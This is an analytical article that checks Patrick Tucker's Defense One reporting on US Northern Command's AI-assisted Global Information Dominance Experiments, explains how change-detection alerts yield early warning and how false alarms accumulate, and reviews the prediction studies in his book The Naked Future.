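# Patrick Tucker's Reporting on Northern Command's Global Information Dominance Experiments and AI Prediction

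## Tucker's July 2021 article and the experiments it described

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) are a series of US military trials of shared data and artificial intelligence (AI), intended partly to give commanders earlier notice of an adversary's moves. US Northern Command began the series in December 2020. The third experiment ended on 15 July 2021, and the general in charge, Glen VanHerck, described it to reporters at the Pentagon on 28 July. Defense One's resulting story, *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, opened with the claim that AI had cut a commander's decision cycle, roughly the time between receiving information and acting on it, from days to minutes "in some instances".

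The reporter was Patrick Tucker, technology editor of Defense One, an online publication about US national security. According to Defense One's *Author Archive*, he had earlier spent nine years as deputy editor of *The Futurist*, and in 2014 he published *The Naked Future*, a book about a world in which people's actions can be predicted. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *Patrick Tucker* adds that he was director of communications for the World Future Society, a non-profit.

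The Pentagon created Northern Command in 2002, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to defend North America. It is one of 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or a function, such as space or transport. The Army, Navy and other services supply their forces. VanHerck, an Air Force general, also led NORAD, the US-Canadian command that has watched over the continent's airspace since 1958.

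The experiments dealt with indications and warning, the branch of intelligence work that involves spotting observable signs that an adversary is preparing to act and telling decision-makers in time. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes the usual three stages. Strategic warning consists of high-level political and strategic evidence that a state is preparing for war. Operational or "ambiguous" warning follows as evidence of military preparations builds up. Tactical or "unambiguous" warning comes, in theory, in the final days, once it is clear that war will begin. A few extra days of warning matter most near the end of this sequence, when war may be only days away.

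The experiments were also part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a larger Pentagon plan to link sensors and commands on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats* compared the plan to a military internet of things, with AI added to make sense of the data. Northern Command was far from having such a system in 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORTHCOM Presses Case for New Approach to Homeland Defense* explained that if a radar picked up a Russian bomber, a controller telephoned a command center, an operator there telephoned the right regional sector, and someone called VanHerck's headquarters only after that.

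### The first three experiments

Northern Command ran the December 2020 experiment as a digital table-top exercise with four other combatant commands (Southern, Indo-Pacific, Transportation and Strategic) and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. According to NORAD and U.S. Northern Command's *U.S. Northern Command executes the second in a series* (2021), the purpose was to prototype AI-enabled early-warning alerts of "peer-level threat movements", meaning those by a military power comparable to the United States. The software searched historical satellite imagery and data from past actions, and alerted participants when an adversary's pattern of activity changed.

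The organisers cared at least as much about who received the alerts, and every command saw the same warnings at the same time. Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, the Air Force officer who planned the first three experiments, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commands used to start collaborating only when they came before the Secretary of Defense or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer. In the experiment, they started at the lowest staff level.

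All 11 combatant commands joined the second experiment, on 22 and 23 March 2021. Participants tried three software decision aids, Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, in a worldwide scenario against two "near-peer" competitors. NORAD was holding a live-fly exercise, Amalgam Dart, in the Arctic at the same time, so participants had real forces and events to respond to as well as simulated ones. They also had live readiness data from an Air Force project called Brown Heron. Planners could check aircraft availability in a shared system instead of making a phone call.

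Breaking Defense, which interviewed VanHerck in July, described the command's tools by function. One integrated radar data, another combined sensor output with other material, including social media, and a third gave the commands a virtual three-dimensional battlefield where they could work together.

In *New Tools to Create Time and Information*, VanHerck (2021) declared the March experiment a success on all three of its goals: a common picture of the threat, earlier indications of adversary actions, and coordinated responses across the commands. In his example, the software flagged a build-up of aircraft at a competitor's base, representatives of several commands proposed responses, and a lead commander decided among them. Feedback from participants was "overwhelmingly positive". This is decent evidence that staff officers liked working from shared alerts, but much weaker evidence that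 the alerts were reliable, and VanHerck published no score for them. He put the cost of the series and its tools at tens of millions of dollars, a fraction of the spending on most major weapons systems.

The third experiment, the subject of Tucker's article, ran from 8 to 15 July 2021, again with all 11 commands. NORAD and U.S. Northern Command's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment* divides it into three stages:

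- Stage one concerned earlier indications and warnings. As Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, a team brought together the early signs from 120 days of geopolitical events and used real-world alerts to highlight what adversaries had done.
- Stage two concerned "contested logistics", the business of moving forces and supplies while an opponent interferes. VanHerck's example was the loss of the Panama Canal. Commanders had to discuss what the loss would mean, find ways around it and judge the risk of each.
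- Stage three demonstrated Matchmaker, a tool from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that generates options for deterring an adversary in a crisis or defending against one in a conflict.

The experiment also had a physical side, in which a Blue Force faced a Red Force at a training center in Alpena, Michigan, and shared data over a cloud network with Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force's Chief Architect Office paid for much of this and ran its own technology demonstration at the same time.

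Only one of the three stages dealt with early warning. The Panama Canal scenario, which appears in nearly every news report, tested how quickly commanders could plan once a route was under threat, not whether software could predict the threat.

### The article and the transcript

VanHerck's briefing of 28 July lasted just under 35 minutes, according to DVIDS's video record, *Northcom Commander Holds Briefing on Global Information Experiments* (2021). The Department of Defense transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), allows readers to check Tucker's article almost line by line. It lists the first questioner as "(Patrick ?) from Defense One". He asked what had happened in the experiment, how VanHerck had used AI in it, and what he planned to do with AI next.

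The reply supplied about half of the article's main quotations, including those about the Panama Canal and about software that counts cars in a parking lot and raises an alert when the number changes. The headline's phrase "days of advanced warning" came later, in an exchange with Jason Sherman of Inside Defense about whether the military had a valid requirement for such tools. Tucker put the two passages next to each other, so a reader could take them for one continuous answer. This barely distorts VanHerck's meaning, because he had already told the first questioner that he was talking about days, "not minutes and hours".

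Tucker's opening sentence is looser. The phrase "decision cycle" does not occur in the transcript, where VanHerck makes two different claims about time. He said that alerts now come days earlier, which gives leaders more time to choose a response, or more "decision space". He also said that machines can do in minutes or seconds some of the image analysis that used to take analysts hours or days. Tucker combined these into a single claim that commanders decide faster. The sentence has some basis, since VanHerck did say that the experiments spur "faster decisions". But he described the analysis before a decision as shrinking from days to minutes, in order to give the commander more time.

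The article contains a few clear errors. Defense One called the event the Global Information Dominance "Exercise" instead of "Experiment". When VanHerck spoke of using "GEOINT", Tucker's bracketed gloss explained it as surveillance satellites "in geosynchronous orbit", which is some 36,000 kilometres up. GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, meaning information drawn from imagery and mapping of places on the Earth, and does not refer to an orbit. The article later uses "geo-intelligence", which is nearly right, and Defense Daily, reporting the same remark, wrote "geospatial intelligence".

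Tucker also named China and Russia as examples of the "peer competitor" in the scenario. VanHerck had declined to name any nation, but his remarks made them easy to infer. He spoke of two nuclear-armed peer competitors, and he told another reporter that the experiment had looked "to the West" and that Indo-Pacific Command had been critical to it.

The article is strongest where it adds background that did not come up at the briefing. VanHerck contrasted his work with what "the services" were doing, and Tucker named the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management experiments and the Army's Project Convergence. He explained that those efforts build new tools, while Northern Command was testing whether people could use tools across services. He considered the command ahead of most of the military in some respects, and cited its work in 2020, when it combined data from troops and retailers to predict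 supply shortages and possible virus hotspots.

Tucker fairly reported VanHerck's cautions that the networks must be secure and reliable, and that Congress and the public must understand AI well enough to know that "machines aren't making decisions". Both come from one answer about challenges and lessons learned. Tucker left out the rest of that answer, in which VanHerck worried that policy and law would fall behind. Analysts sometimes hold intelligence for days before releasing it, and VanHerck wanted commands to share the raw data sooner, which existing policy might not allow. All of these cautions are about getting the system adopted, and VanHerck offered none about the system being wrong.

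Tucker quotes only Glen VanHerck in the Defense One article, and he does not report how many alerts preceded a real move or how many were false alarms. The missing figures are not wholly Tucker's fault. VanHerck gave none, and no reporter in the room asked for them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) also acknowledged that much of the experiment was secret. But Tucker could easily have called an outside expert, who might have raised the question.

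The article omits two other exchanges that would have changed its tone. When Sherman asked what the new technology was, VanHerck replied, "I'm not sure there's new technology here, to be candid with you." Tucker quoted him saying that the sensors and data already existed, but himself referred to "new artificial intelligence abilities". Another reporter asked whether such a system might lead to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

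Readers of the article also had no way of knowing that VanHerck was promoting the software within the Defense Department. He had no authority to buy it himself and hoped that someone else in the department would take over the tools and field them. He had told Breaking Defense two weeks earlier that he would make the case for AI decision tools to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and at the briefing he said that he would see the Deputy Secretary the next day. His advocacy does not make his claims false, but it is a reason to want a second source for them.

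### Coverage elsewhere

Other outlets made stronger claims about prediction than Tucker did. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) said the tools might let the Pentagon "predict the future with some reliability", and compared the idea to *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen. But it also pointed readers to the full transcript and reported that the underlying technology was not new, which Tucker had not mentioned. Engadget's *Pentagon believes its precognitive AI can predict events 'days in advance'* had the most sensational headline of the group, though its text was rather sober. It said the system was "not as mystical as it sounds", looked for unusual numbers of cars or aircraft, and could not tell for certain what was going on.

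The story changed as it passed from one outlet to the next. VanHerck applied the phrase "line of communication" to the Panama Canal in its military sense, a route for moving forces and supplies. Engadget turned this into "communications in the Panama Canal", and Computing's *Pentagon tests predictive AI to see threats in advance* used the same words. Computing also reported that if satellite images showed hostile troops on the move, the system could predict where they were likely to deploy. VanHerck did not claim this; his examples were of machines noticing how many aircraft stood on a ramp, or that a submarine was getting ready to leave.

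Tucker's wording was more restrained. He used the verb "predict" twice, once for threats and once for the pandemic work. VanHerck did not use it at the briefing, although three weeks earlier he had written in an article that the military needed "predictive analysis tools".

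## What the "days" of warning consisted of

VanHerck's car-park example shows how the alerts worked. The Pentagon transcript, *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, gives the outline. Strohmeyer, who planned the experiments, filled in the last steps for Air Force Magazine, as Air & Space Forces Magazine was then called. Together they describe an alert as follows:

1. Software counts the cars at a place connected with a competitor's forces, in one image after another.
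2. Over time the counts add up to a normal level for that place, part of what the military calls its "pattern of life".
3. Operators set a threshold, meaning how far a count may stray from normal before it matters.
4. A new count crosses the threshold and the software raises an alert.
5. The command points another sensor at the place, such as an imaging satellite, for a closer look.
6. A person studies the result, compares it with other intelligence and judges whether something is going on.

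As an invented example, suppose the car park at a bomber base usually holds 35 to 45 cars. If the threshold is 60, a count of 80 raises an alert. A threshold of 50 would catch a smaller build-up, but it would also raise alerts on staff training days. The count doesn't show why the cars are there. Strohmeyer was rightly tentative about the final step, in which an analyst concludes that the adversary "might be moving down the path" towards something unwelcome.

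In April 2022, VanHerck described other warning signs to the Defense Writers Group (2022), a forum in which reporters question defence officials: vehicles at command posts, weapons leaving their storage sites and loading equipment around bombers. These have fewer innocent explanations than a full car park, although a military exercise can produce all of them. He also said the software could turn sensors towards a suspicious place by itself, which would automate the fifth step.

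### Reading, detecting and forecasting

The word "predict", as the press used it, covered three different jobs:

- **Reading existing images sooner.** A satellite has already taken the picture, and software examines it within minutes, so it does not wait for an analyst. The information is the same, but it arrives earlier.
- **Change detection.** Software compares the latest count with the normal level and raises an alert when they differ. The alert describes the present.
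- **Forecasting.** Someone states beforehand that a given event will happen in a given period, with a stated or implied probability: for example, a 70 percent chance that the bombers will leave within five days.

Only forecasting is prediction in the strict sense, and nearly everything VanHerck described belongs to the other two. He said the "primary difference" was that the command now examined satellite images "within minutes or near real-time", whereas in the past analysts might never have looked at them. He came closest to describing a forecast when he said a machine could tell "if a missile's going to launch". FedScoop also quoted him on giving commanders "both current and predictive information", but he did not explain what the predictive part was.

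Reading satellite images faster is enough to produce days of warning. In the timeline below, forces begin building up at a base on day 0, a satellite photographs them that day, and they move on day 5.

| Day | At the base | If an analyst reads the image on day 3 | If software reads it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The build-up begins | The image waits | Alert, with five days left |
| 3 | The build-up continues | Alert, with two days left | Leaders have already had three days to respond |
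| 5 | The forces move | | |

The command gains three days of warning without anyone making a forecast. Warning time is the time between when a person or a machine reads the image and when the move happens, so faster reading can add no more days than the image would have spent waiting. VanHerck said that analysts sometimes held intelligence for days, which makes a gain of a few days quite believable. The gain could be larger at a place that no analyst was watching, where the image might have sat unread until after the move.

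The timeline shows a favorable case for the software. A satellite may not pass over on day 0, or cloud may block its view, and a slow build-up may not cross the threshold until day 2 or 3. Each of these delays shortens the warning by the same amount.

VanHerck once gave a specific number of days, in a July 2021 interview with Breaking Defense. He discussed the Russian build-up near Ukraine that March and asked what diplomats could have done with "three additional days of notification". He called this a "hypothetical scenario", and it was not a result of the experiments. The example also shows how detection differs from forecasting. Russia did not invade that spring, so an early alert would have been right about the troops even though a forecast of an imminent invasion would have been wrong.

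It is also unclear how much of the warning came from live monitoring. Col. David Morgan, who headed the command's analysis and experimentation division, told Air Force Magazine that the first three experiments had mainly applied AI to historical data from "previous competitor activities". VanHerck told reporters that the command had been doing this kind of monitoring "for over a year". Both may be right, since a command can watch some sites live and still replay old data in an experiment. Replaying old data is a sensible first step because the testers know when the adversary moved and can calculate how much sooner the software would have flagged it. But the testers also know where to look, and a collection of past moves contains few of the uneventful weeks in which most false alarms would occur.

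### Existing data and the Pathfinder software

VanHerck acknowledged that neither the technology nor the data was new, which supports this plainer account of the days of warning. He compared the method to the way Amazon and Google pool their data, and a Northern Command spokesperson told FedScoop that the experiments "relied on existing capabilities used in innovative ways". If the sensors were the same, the extra time had to come from what the command did with their output.

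The North Warning System is a chain of radars across Canada and Alaska that dates from the 1970s and 1980s. According to VanHerck, about 98 percent of its data had gone unanalysed. A program called Pathfinder used machine learning to assess all the raw data from the radars, most of which the usual processing discarded.

He gave the Defense Writers Group the example of a man who flew a gyrocopter, a very small rotor aircraft, into Washington in 2015 and landed it on the Capitol lawn. No radar track showed the flight at the time, but the full track appeared when the command later used Pathfinder to combine data from military, commercial and civil aviation sources.

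This is good evidence that useful information was going to waste, but weaker evidence that the software could have given warning. The engineers knew which flight they were looking for, and VanHerck did not say how many other tracks the software would have drawn that day. Also, 98 percent of the data is not 98 percent of the threats, since radars also pick up birds and weather. Pathfinder deals with things already in the air, where it could gain minutes or hours, so it cannot account for the days of warning.

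VanHerck also said that the command could field the tools "tomorrow". He wanted staff to work out tactics while using the software and to skip the usual developmental and operational testing, which can take years. This approach has some merit when the software only suggests where a person should look, but formal testing is also when someone would normally measure how often the alerts are wrong.

### How false alarms add up

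A false alarm is an alert raised when no one is preparing a hostile move. Even a low rate of false alarms can far outnumber the real alerts, because real preparations are rare. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose the command watches 274 sites every day for a year, or about 100,000 site-days. An adversary is preparing something on 10 of them. The detector catches 90 percent of these real cases and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the other site-days. An independent second check, perhaps by another satellite and an analyst, then confirms 95 percent of the true alerts and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones.

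| | Real preparations | Ordinary days |
|---|---|---|
| Site-days watched | 10 | 99,990 |
| Alerts from the detector | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Alerts left after the second look | 8.55 | about 50 |

Before the second look, fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. Afterwards, 8.55 out of about 58.5 are true, or roughly 15 percent. This would be useful to an intelligence staff, which would have about one alert a week to investigate and would catch most of the real preparations. It would be much less useful to a commander deciding whether to move forces based on a single alert, since about six in seven alerts would be false.

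The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the detector gave false alarms on 0.1 percent of ordinary days and still caught 90 percent of the real cases, about 63 percent of the alerts left after the second look would be true. A stricter threshold would probably miss more real cases, however.

The arithmetic also holds only if the second look is independent of the first. A sharper image of the same full car park confirms that the cars are there, but an exercise that triggered a false alert may mislead the analyst too. However, the example treats every site separately, and a real build-up would probably show at several places at once. Simultaneous alerts from a bomber base, a weapons store and a command post would be much stronger evidence than any one of them. This is the best argument for combining many sources, as Northern Command was trying to do.

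Northern Command has not published the number of sites it watched in its experiments, the number of real preparations that took place there, the share of them that the software caught, the false-alarm rate or the performance of the second look. The real system may have been far better than this example, or worse.

### From validation to the February 2023 balloon

VanHerck said at the July 2021 briefing that he hoped to validate the tools the following spring, in a worldwide exercise led by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Morgan told Air Force Magazine that the fourth experiment, due in early spring 2022 alongside several other exercises, would run the software in real time. A real-time test would have been a chance to count hits and false alarms on events whose outcomes nobody yet knew.

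The fourth experiment had taken place by 25 April 2022, when VanHerck met the Defense Writers Group, but he reported no score from it. Asked about AI, he replied, "I don't have what I need". He maintained that the experiments had shown that the capability existed, and he blamed the Pentagon's slow, step-by-step way of developing and buying software. His complaint was therefore about getting the tools into use, not about their accuracy. He had called them ready to field "tomorrow" nine months earlier and was still hoping that the department would take them over.

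A more public embarrassment came in February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States and an American fighter shot it down over the Atlantic. Two days later, VanHerck told reporters that "we did not detect those threats" and described a "domain awareness gap". Defense One (2023) reported the admission and included a note by Tucker on the possible use of lasers or other directed energy against the balloon.

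VanHerck did admit a failure to detect Chinese balloons, but he was talking about earlier flights, as Axios' *Top general says U.S. failed to detect previous Chinese balloons* (2023) made clear. The transcript that Erickson published as *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (2023) shows that reporters had asked him about four earlier balloons, three during the Trump administration and one early in the Biden administration. He said of the balloon in the news that "the domain awareness was there as it approached Alaska", and that he had not shot it down there because it posed no physical military threat.

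The episode therefore has little bearing on the car-park alerts, which concerned bases on the ground. At least three of the four missed balloons also flew before or only just after the first experiment. Intelligence agencies later identified the balloons from other sources, so some of the relevant information existed but reached VanHerck too late, which partly supports his diagnosis.

The balloons cast more doubt on Pathfinder, because analysing the raw radar data had not stopped slow objects from getting past NORAD. In 2021 VanHerck had said that the software could assess 100 percent of the North Warning System's data. But on 12 February 2023, in a briefing that Erickson published as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), VanHerck explained that radars used "velocity gates", filters that discard slow-moving objects as clutter.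 NORAD had loosened some of these only after the balloon. Pathfinder may not have covered every site, since in April 2022 VanHerck was still asking for just over $5 million to digitise some of the radars.

The false-alarm problem appeared in practice when NORAD loosened the filters. It began to see more objects, and fighters shot down three unidentified ones in three days. Dalton, the assistant secretary, said that the radar changes might partly explain the increase, and that companies and researchers also flew things at those heights for harmless reasons. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Lt. Gen. Pelletier of NORAD told Canadian parliamentarians that the change adjusted a filter that separates objects from "radar anomalies". Task & Purpose, a military news site, later reported that NORAD was detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week. NORAD staff had started to identify the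 owners by searching Google for hobbyists' websites.

### Under the Pentagon's AI office

By then, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had created in 2022, had taken over the experiments. It restarted the series with the Joint Chiefs on 30 January 2023, a few days before the balloon came down. Dietlin (2023), in *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments*, called the fifth experiment the department's first joint, globally integrated one "of this level and scale". That description is generous, since all 11 combatant commands had taken part in 2021. Payne's video of the same title (2023) announced four rounds for the year, with Strohmeyer as mission commander.

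The emphasis then moved away from early warning. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), the eighth experiment, in December, focused on global integration and "joint fires", meaning attacks that several services coordinate. Its goal was a "minimum viable capability", a first version good enough to use, for the JADC2 plan. By then the department had added "Combined" to the plan's name to include allies, making it CJADC2.

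GIDE 9, in March 2024, tested generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, on logistics. Breaking Defense reported that one group of staff officers used the software to plan the movement of supplies and units, while another used the traditional process. The assessors did not know which group had written each plan. Strohmeyer found the software valuable "for certain use cases" and insisted that its output was a draft for people to check against the sources. He gave no scores. Still, using a control group and blind assessors made this a better test than any Northern Command had described for its warning tools. The same design would work well for those tools. Two teams could watch the same sites, one with the alerts and one without, and record when each noticed a change.

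The most thorough public review is *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By April 2025 the Pentagon had held twelve of the experiments, roughly one every three months, and was using live data on operational networks. Officials told GAO that the experiments had generally been successful. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. Another experiment connected two large data systems so that planners could see supply problems as they changed a plan.

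Those are real gains, but they concern targeting and logistics. GAO gave no figure for warning time, although it noted that other positive examples were classified. It listed an AI-based decision support system at Northern Command, meant to help users "anticipate, monitor, and respond to destabilizing activities", so the command had kept some version of VanHerck's idea. GAO also found that the department had no framework for measuring progress towards CJADC2 and had not widely shared the lessons of the experiments. In early 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation for such a framework as open.

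The series continued. MeriTalk reported that the AI office launched a spin-off called GIDE X in 2025 to deal with data integration problems. In July 2026 the office's web page, CDAO's *CJADC2*, still described the main experiments as quarterly and said they were meant to improve the force's capacity to "detect, deter, and dominate", but it gave no results. Five years after VanHerck spoke of "days", none of these public accounts gave an average warning time, a comparison with unaided analysts or a count of false alarms.

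Outsiders have since found it harder to follow the work. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office, under a presidential order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government. The office said that existing programs would continue, but it removed most details of its leadership from its website. The Pentagon was also turning the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and intelligence work, into a program of record, or formal acquisition program, but its spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who was in charge of Maven. In 2021, a reporter had asked VanHerck whether his own package of tools was on its way to becoming a program of record, and he did not know.

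## The Naked Future and Tucker's other reports on prediction

Tucker wrote about prediction well before VanHerck's briefing. In *The Naked Future* (2014), he argued that phones, sensors and websites were recording so much about people that their behaviour was becoming predictable, as were many of the events their combined behaviour produces. He called this constant flow of data telemetry, a term for measuring something in one place and sending the result elsewhere to be recorded. Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute summarised the book in a review for Global Observatory, *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future*. According to Nguyen, Tucker believed that the age of "big data" was giving way to a "telemetric age", in which streams of measurements connect people, objects and computers in real time.

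In the book's opening scene, as retold in Reason's *Welcome to the Naked Future*, a phone owner gets a message saying that they will run into an old girlfriend, that she will announce her engagement, and that they should act surprised. The owner congratulates her too soon, which alarms her because she has not made the engagement public.

Tucker set out the argument in June 2014 at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. Tucker and Myers's *The Naked Future* is the transcript of the event, which Joanne Myers hosted. He cited a forecast that the world would have 44 times as much digital information in 2020 as in 2009, and concluded that nobody could opt out. He said governments and companies already used this data to predict what people would do. He wanted individuals to demand their own data, and laws to protect it, so that they could make the predictions themselves. He expected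 the technology to spread as computers had, from universities and the military to business and then to consumers.

### Predicting where someone will be in 80 weeks

Tucker told the audience that John Krumm of Microsoft had paid people to carry GPS receivers and, after 3,200 days of recordings, could predict a subject's location 80 weeks ahead with over 80 percent accuracy. His number of days is too low by a factor of ten. *Far Out* (Sadilek and Krumm, 2012) used 32,268 days of data, or about 88 years, combined from 703 subjects, of which 307 were people and 396 were vehicles such as shuttles and vans. The average record lasted about 46 days.

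Their most successful model divides the map into triangles with sides of 400 metres. It keeps each subject's ten most visited triangles and groups the rest as "other". For each day, it records the subject's location every hour, the day of the week and whether it was a holiday. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then reduces these days to a few recurring patterns, or "eigendays". One eigenday might combine evenings at home with working hours at an office. Any real day is roughly the subject's average day plus a weighted mix of eigendays, and ten eigendays could reconstruct almost every subject's record with over 90 percent accuracy. To forecast where a subject will be at a given hour, the model uses the day of the week and the holiday calendar to choose the weights, then picks the most likely place.

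A forecast for a Wednesday 80 weeks away therefore uses almost the same information as one for next Wednesday, so forecasting 80 weeks ahead is less remarkable than it sounds.

Sadilek and Krumm trained the model on the first half of each record and tested it on the second. It chose the right place about 84 percent of the time for people carrying GPS loggers, so "over 80 percent" is correct. But the 80 weeks come from a separate analysis of one subject with 162 weeks of data, which measured the error in kilometres. For the average subject, the test reached only about 23 days ahead. Tucker combined the two results in both the talk and the book. Sadilek and Krumm encouraged this reading by concluding that they could predict the location of "hundreds of subjects even years into the future".

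The model predicted routine behavior well. For people, Wednesdays were the easiest days to predict and weekends the hardest, and some unusual weeks produced large errors. Sadilek and Krumm suggested that the model could also measure how far a day departed from a subject's usual patterns, but they left this to future work. Measuring such departures would be change detection, the method that produced Northern Command's car-park alerts.

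### Predicting illness from Twitter

Tucker's second example was a study of New Yorkers on Twitter. He said Adam Sadilek and researchers from Johns Hopkins University had used 4 million tweets from about 6,000 people to predict 18 percent of the flu transmissions among them. The study was Sadilek, Kautz and Silenzio's *Predicting Disease Transmission from Geo-Tagged Micro-Blog Data* (2012). All three worked at the University of Rochester, though they trained their software partly on tweets obtained from Johns Hopkins researchers.

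The researchers collected a month of tweets from the New York area, starting on 18 May 2010, and concentrated on 6,237 people who had each attached a location to more than 100 of them. One program picked out tweets by people who seemed to be ill, distinguishing "I feel sick" from "so sick of" and "Bieber fever". The researchers counted a person as ill for up to four days after such a tweet. A second program then tried to infer each person's sick days from other people's data. It considered how many of the person's Twitter friends had been ill that week, and how often the person had visited a 100-metre square within 12 hours of someone ill being there.

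In the program's best result, 94 percent of the days it marked as sick were sick days by this measure, and it found 18 percent of all sick days, a share known as recall. Tucker's 18 percent therefore refers to days of illness. The program did not identify who had infected whom. The illnesses included any infection with flu-like symptoms, and no doctor or laboratory test confirmed them. The researchers described the recall as "good" in their abstract, but later in the paper they called it relatively low and acknowledged that about 80 percent of infections had left no evidence in the data they used.

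For every 100 sick days, then, the program would find 18, miss 82 and raise about one false alarm. This might be useful to someone deciding whether to get a flu jab, but it would be a poor record for a military warning system, where a single miss can do great harm. Still, the program was forecasting in the strict sense, since it predicted over 10 percent of cases a week ahead with 90 percent confidence. Unlike Northern Command, Sadilek and colleagues published both error rates.

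### A superpower or a surveillance state

Tucker knew that location forecasts would help a stalker, but he said the danger depended on who had them. "If you've got it, it is a superpower," he told the Carnegie Council, but if only someone else has it, "you are living in a surveillance state". He thought most people would use the forecasts to avoid acquaintances they did not want to meet. He also imagined an app that would warn users against purchases they were likely to regret.

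The argument has a gap even if everyone gets the same forecasts. People usually know where they plan to be next Wednesday, so a forecast of their movements is more useful to others than to them. The police can also make arrests based on a forecast, a power that citizens lack even if they have the same forecast about the police.

Nguyen, who was in the audience, asked why individuals would overcome governments' and companies' advantages in money and data. Tucker replied that companies would eventually profit more from selling people insights from their own data than from selling those insights to other businesses. He admitted that this was "somewhat of an article of faith", though he thought the history of technology since 2000 supported it. He added that institutions could not keep data to themselves because using it exposed it, citing Edward Snowden's leaks from the National Security Agency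 (NSA) and the data breaches at the retailer Target. These are weak examples. Snowden showed the public what the NSA collected, but did not give anyone else its computers or its access to other people's records.

When another questioner brought up China, Tucker conceded that much of his hope depended on living in a democracy whose economy let start-ups flourish. He expected a government somewhere to eventually arrest someone pre-emptively, and he had no clear solution.

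Nguyen's review pointed out that predictions can be false positives, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or false negatives, such as the failure of many policymakers to foresee renewed violence in South Sudan. Nguyen found the claim of a new telemetric age "bold" but "not airtight", and asked what the fallen governments of Egypt, Tunisia and Libya would have done with a tool for predicting the Arab Spring. Reason was more sympathetic. It thought Tucker had made a good case that the benefits would greatly offset the drawbacks, but complained that he called for more accountable police and government agencies without really exploring how to achieve that.

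### Prediction in Defense One

At Defense One, Tucker wrote about the institutions that already had the data. In April 2015 he hosted an online discussion with two government research managers to accompany Defense One's *Can the Military Make a Prediction Machine?* One was Jason Matheny of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. His Open Source Indicators program, which began in 2011, funded projects that monitored tens of thousands of blogs, news reports and social media feeds for signs of coming events.

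The article reported two successes for the program. In 2012 Naren Ramakrishnan, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, used public internet data to predict Mexico's Yo Soy 132 protest movement and the "Friendship Bridge" protests in Brazil and Paraguay. The article did not report how many of the protests he predicted never happened, so readers could not tell how reliable the method was.

A third example came from Kalev Leetaru of Georgetown University, who used a huge collection of public reports to "predict", after the event, where Osama bin Laden had been hiding. Defense One wrote that he had identified the spot in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Nguyen's review said, more exactly, that he had placed bin Laden within 124 miles of the town. A circle of that radius covers about 48,000 square miles, nearly the area of England, and includes Islamabad and Peshawar. The estimate might have narrowed a search,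 but it could not have identified the house. Leetaru also already knew bin Laden's location when he chose what to analyse.

Defense One also reported that such indicators had failed to predict the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and it discussed how a machine could learn causes instead of correlations. Paul Cohen, the other manager, ran a program called Big Mechanism at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which aimed to have computers assemble fragments of research into models of cause and effect, starting with cancer. The distinction matters for military warning. A full car park may often precede a bomber deployment, but the cars do not cause it, and the connection disappears if the crews start arriving by bus. Loading weapons is harder to skip because an armed attack requires it.

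The article also noted that people change what they post once they know governments are reading it. Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said this worried him.

In 2020, ExecutiveGov's *JAIC Unveils AI-Based Supply Chain Forecast Tech* credited Defense One with the news of Salus, a prototype from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. *The Pentagon Will Use AI to Predict Panic Buying, COVID-19 Hotspots*, in Defense One's sister publication Government Executive, explained that Salus combined public data with retailers' sales records to forecast shortages and outbreaks by ZIP code, or sometimes for a single store. Northern Command and the National Guard were its first users. In Roll Call's *Tech, retailers join Pentagon’s AI unit to help with COVID-19 logistics* (2020), the center's technology chief, Nand Mulchandani, said that retailers could also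 use the projections to restock their shelves. The retail data did not identify individual shoppers.

The command's best-known forecast was about Stamford, Connecticut. According to Defense One's *How the Pandemic Is Helping The Military Prep For World War III*, a briefing on 14 April 2020 warned that the city was about to become a COVID-19 hotspot. Gen. Terrence O'Shaughnessy, VanHerck's predecessor, sent 53 more medical staff there, and cases rose. The article reported 412 new cases on 19 April and 2,109 on 22 April. The second figure is probably a running total, since that many new cases in a day would be extraordinary for a city of about 135,000.

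This was a real forecast, and the command acted on it. But Stamford is a commuter city near New York, then the centre of the American outbreak, so predicting a rise there was not very surprising. Defense One did not report how many other places the system had flagged, or how many of those had no rise. It noted the "big difference" between sending a few dozen medical staff and directing forces against an advanced adversary. Strohmeyer, who later planned the experiments, helped run the pandemic work and explained it to Defense One.

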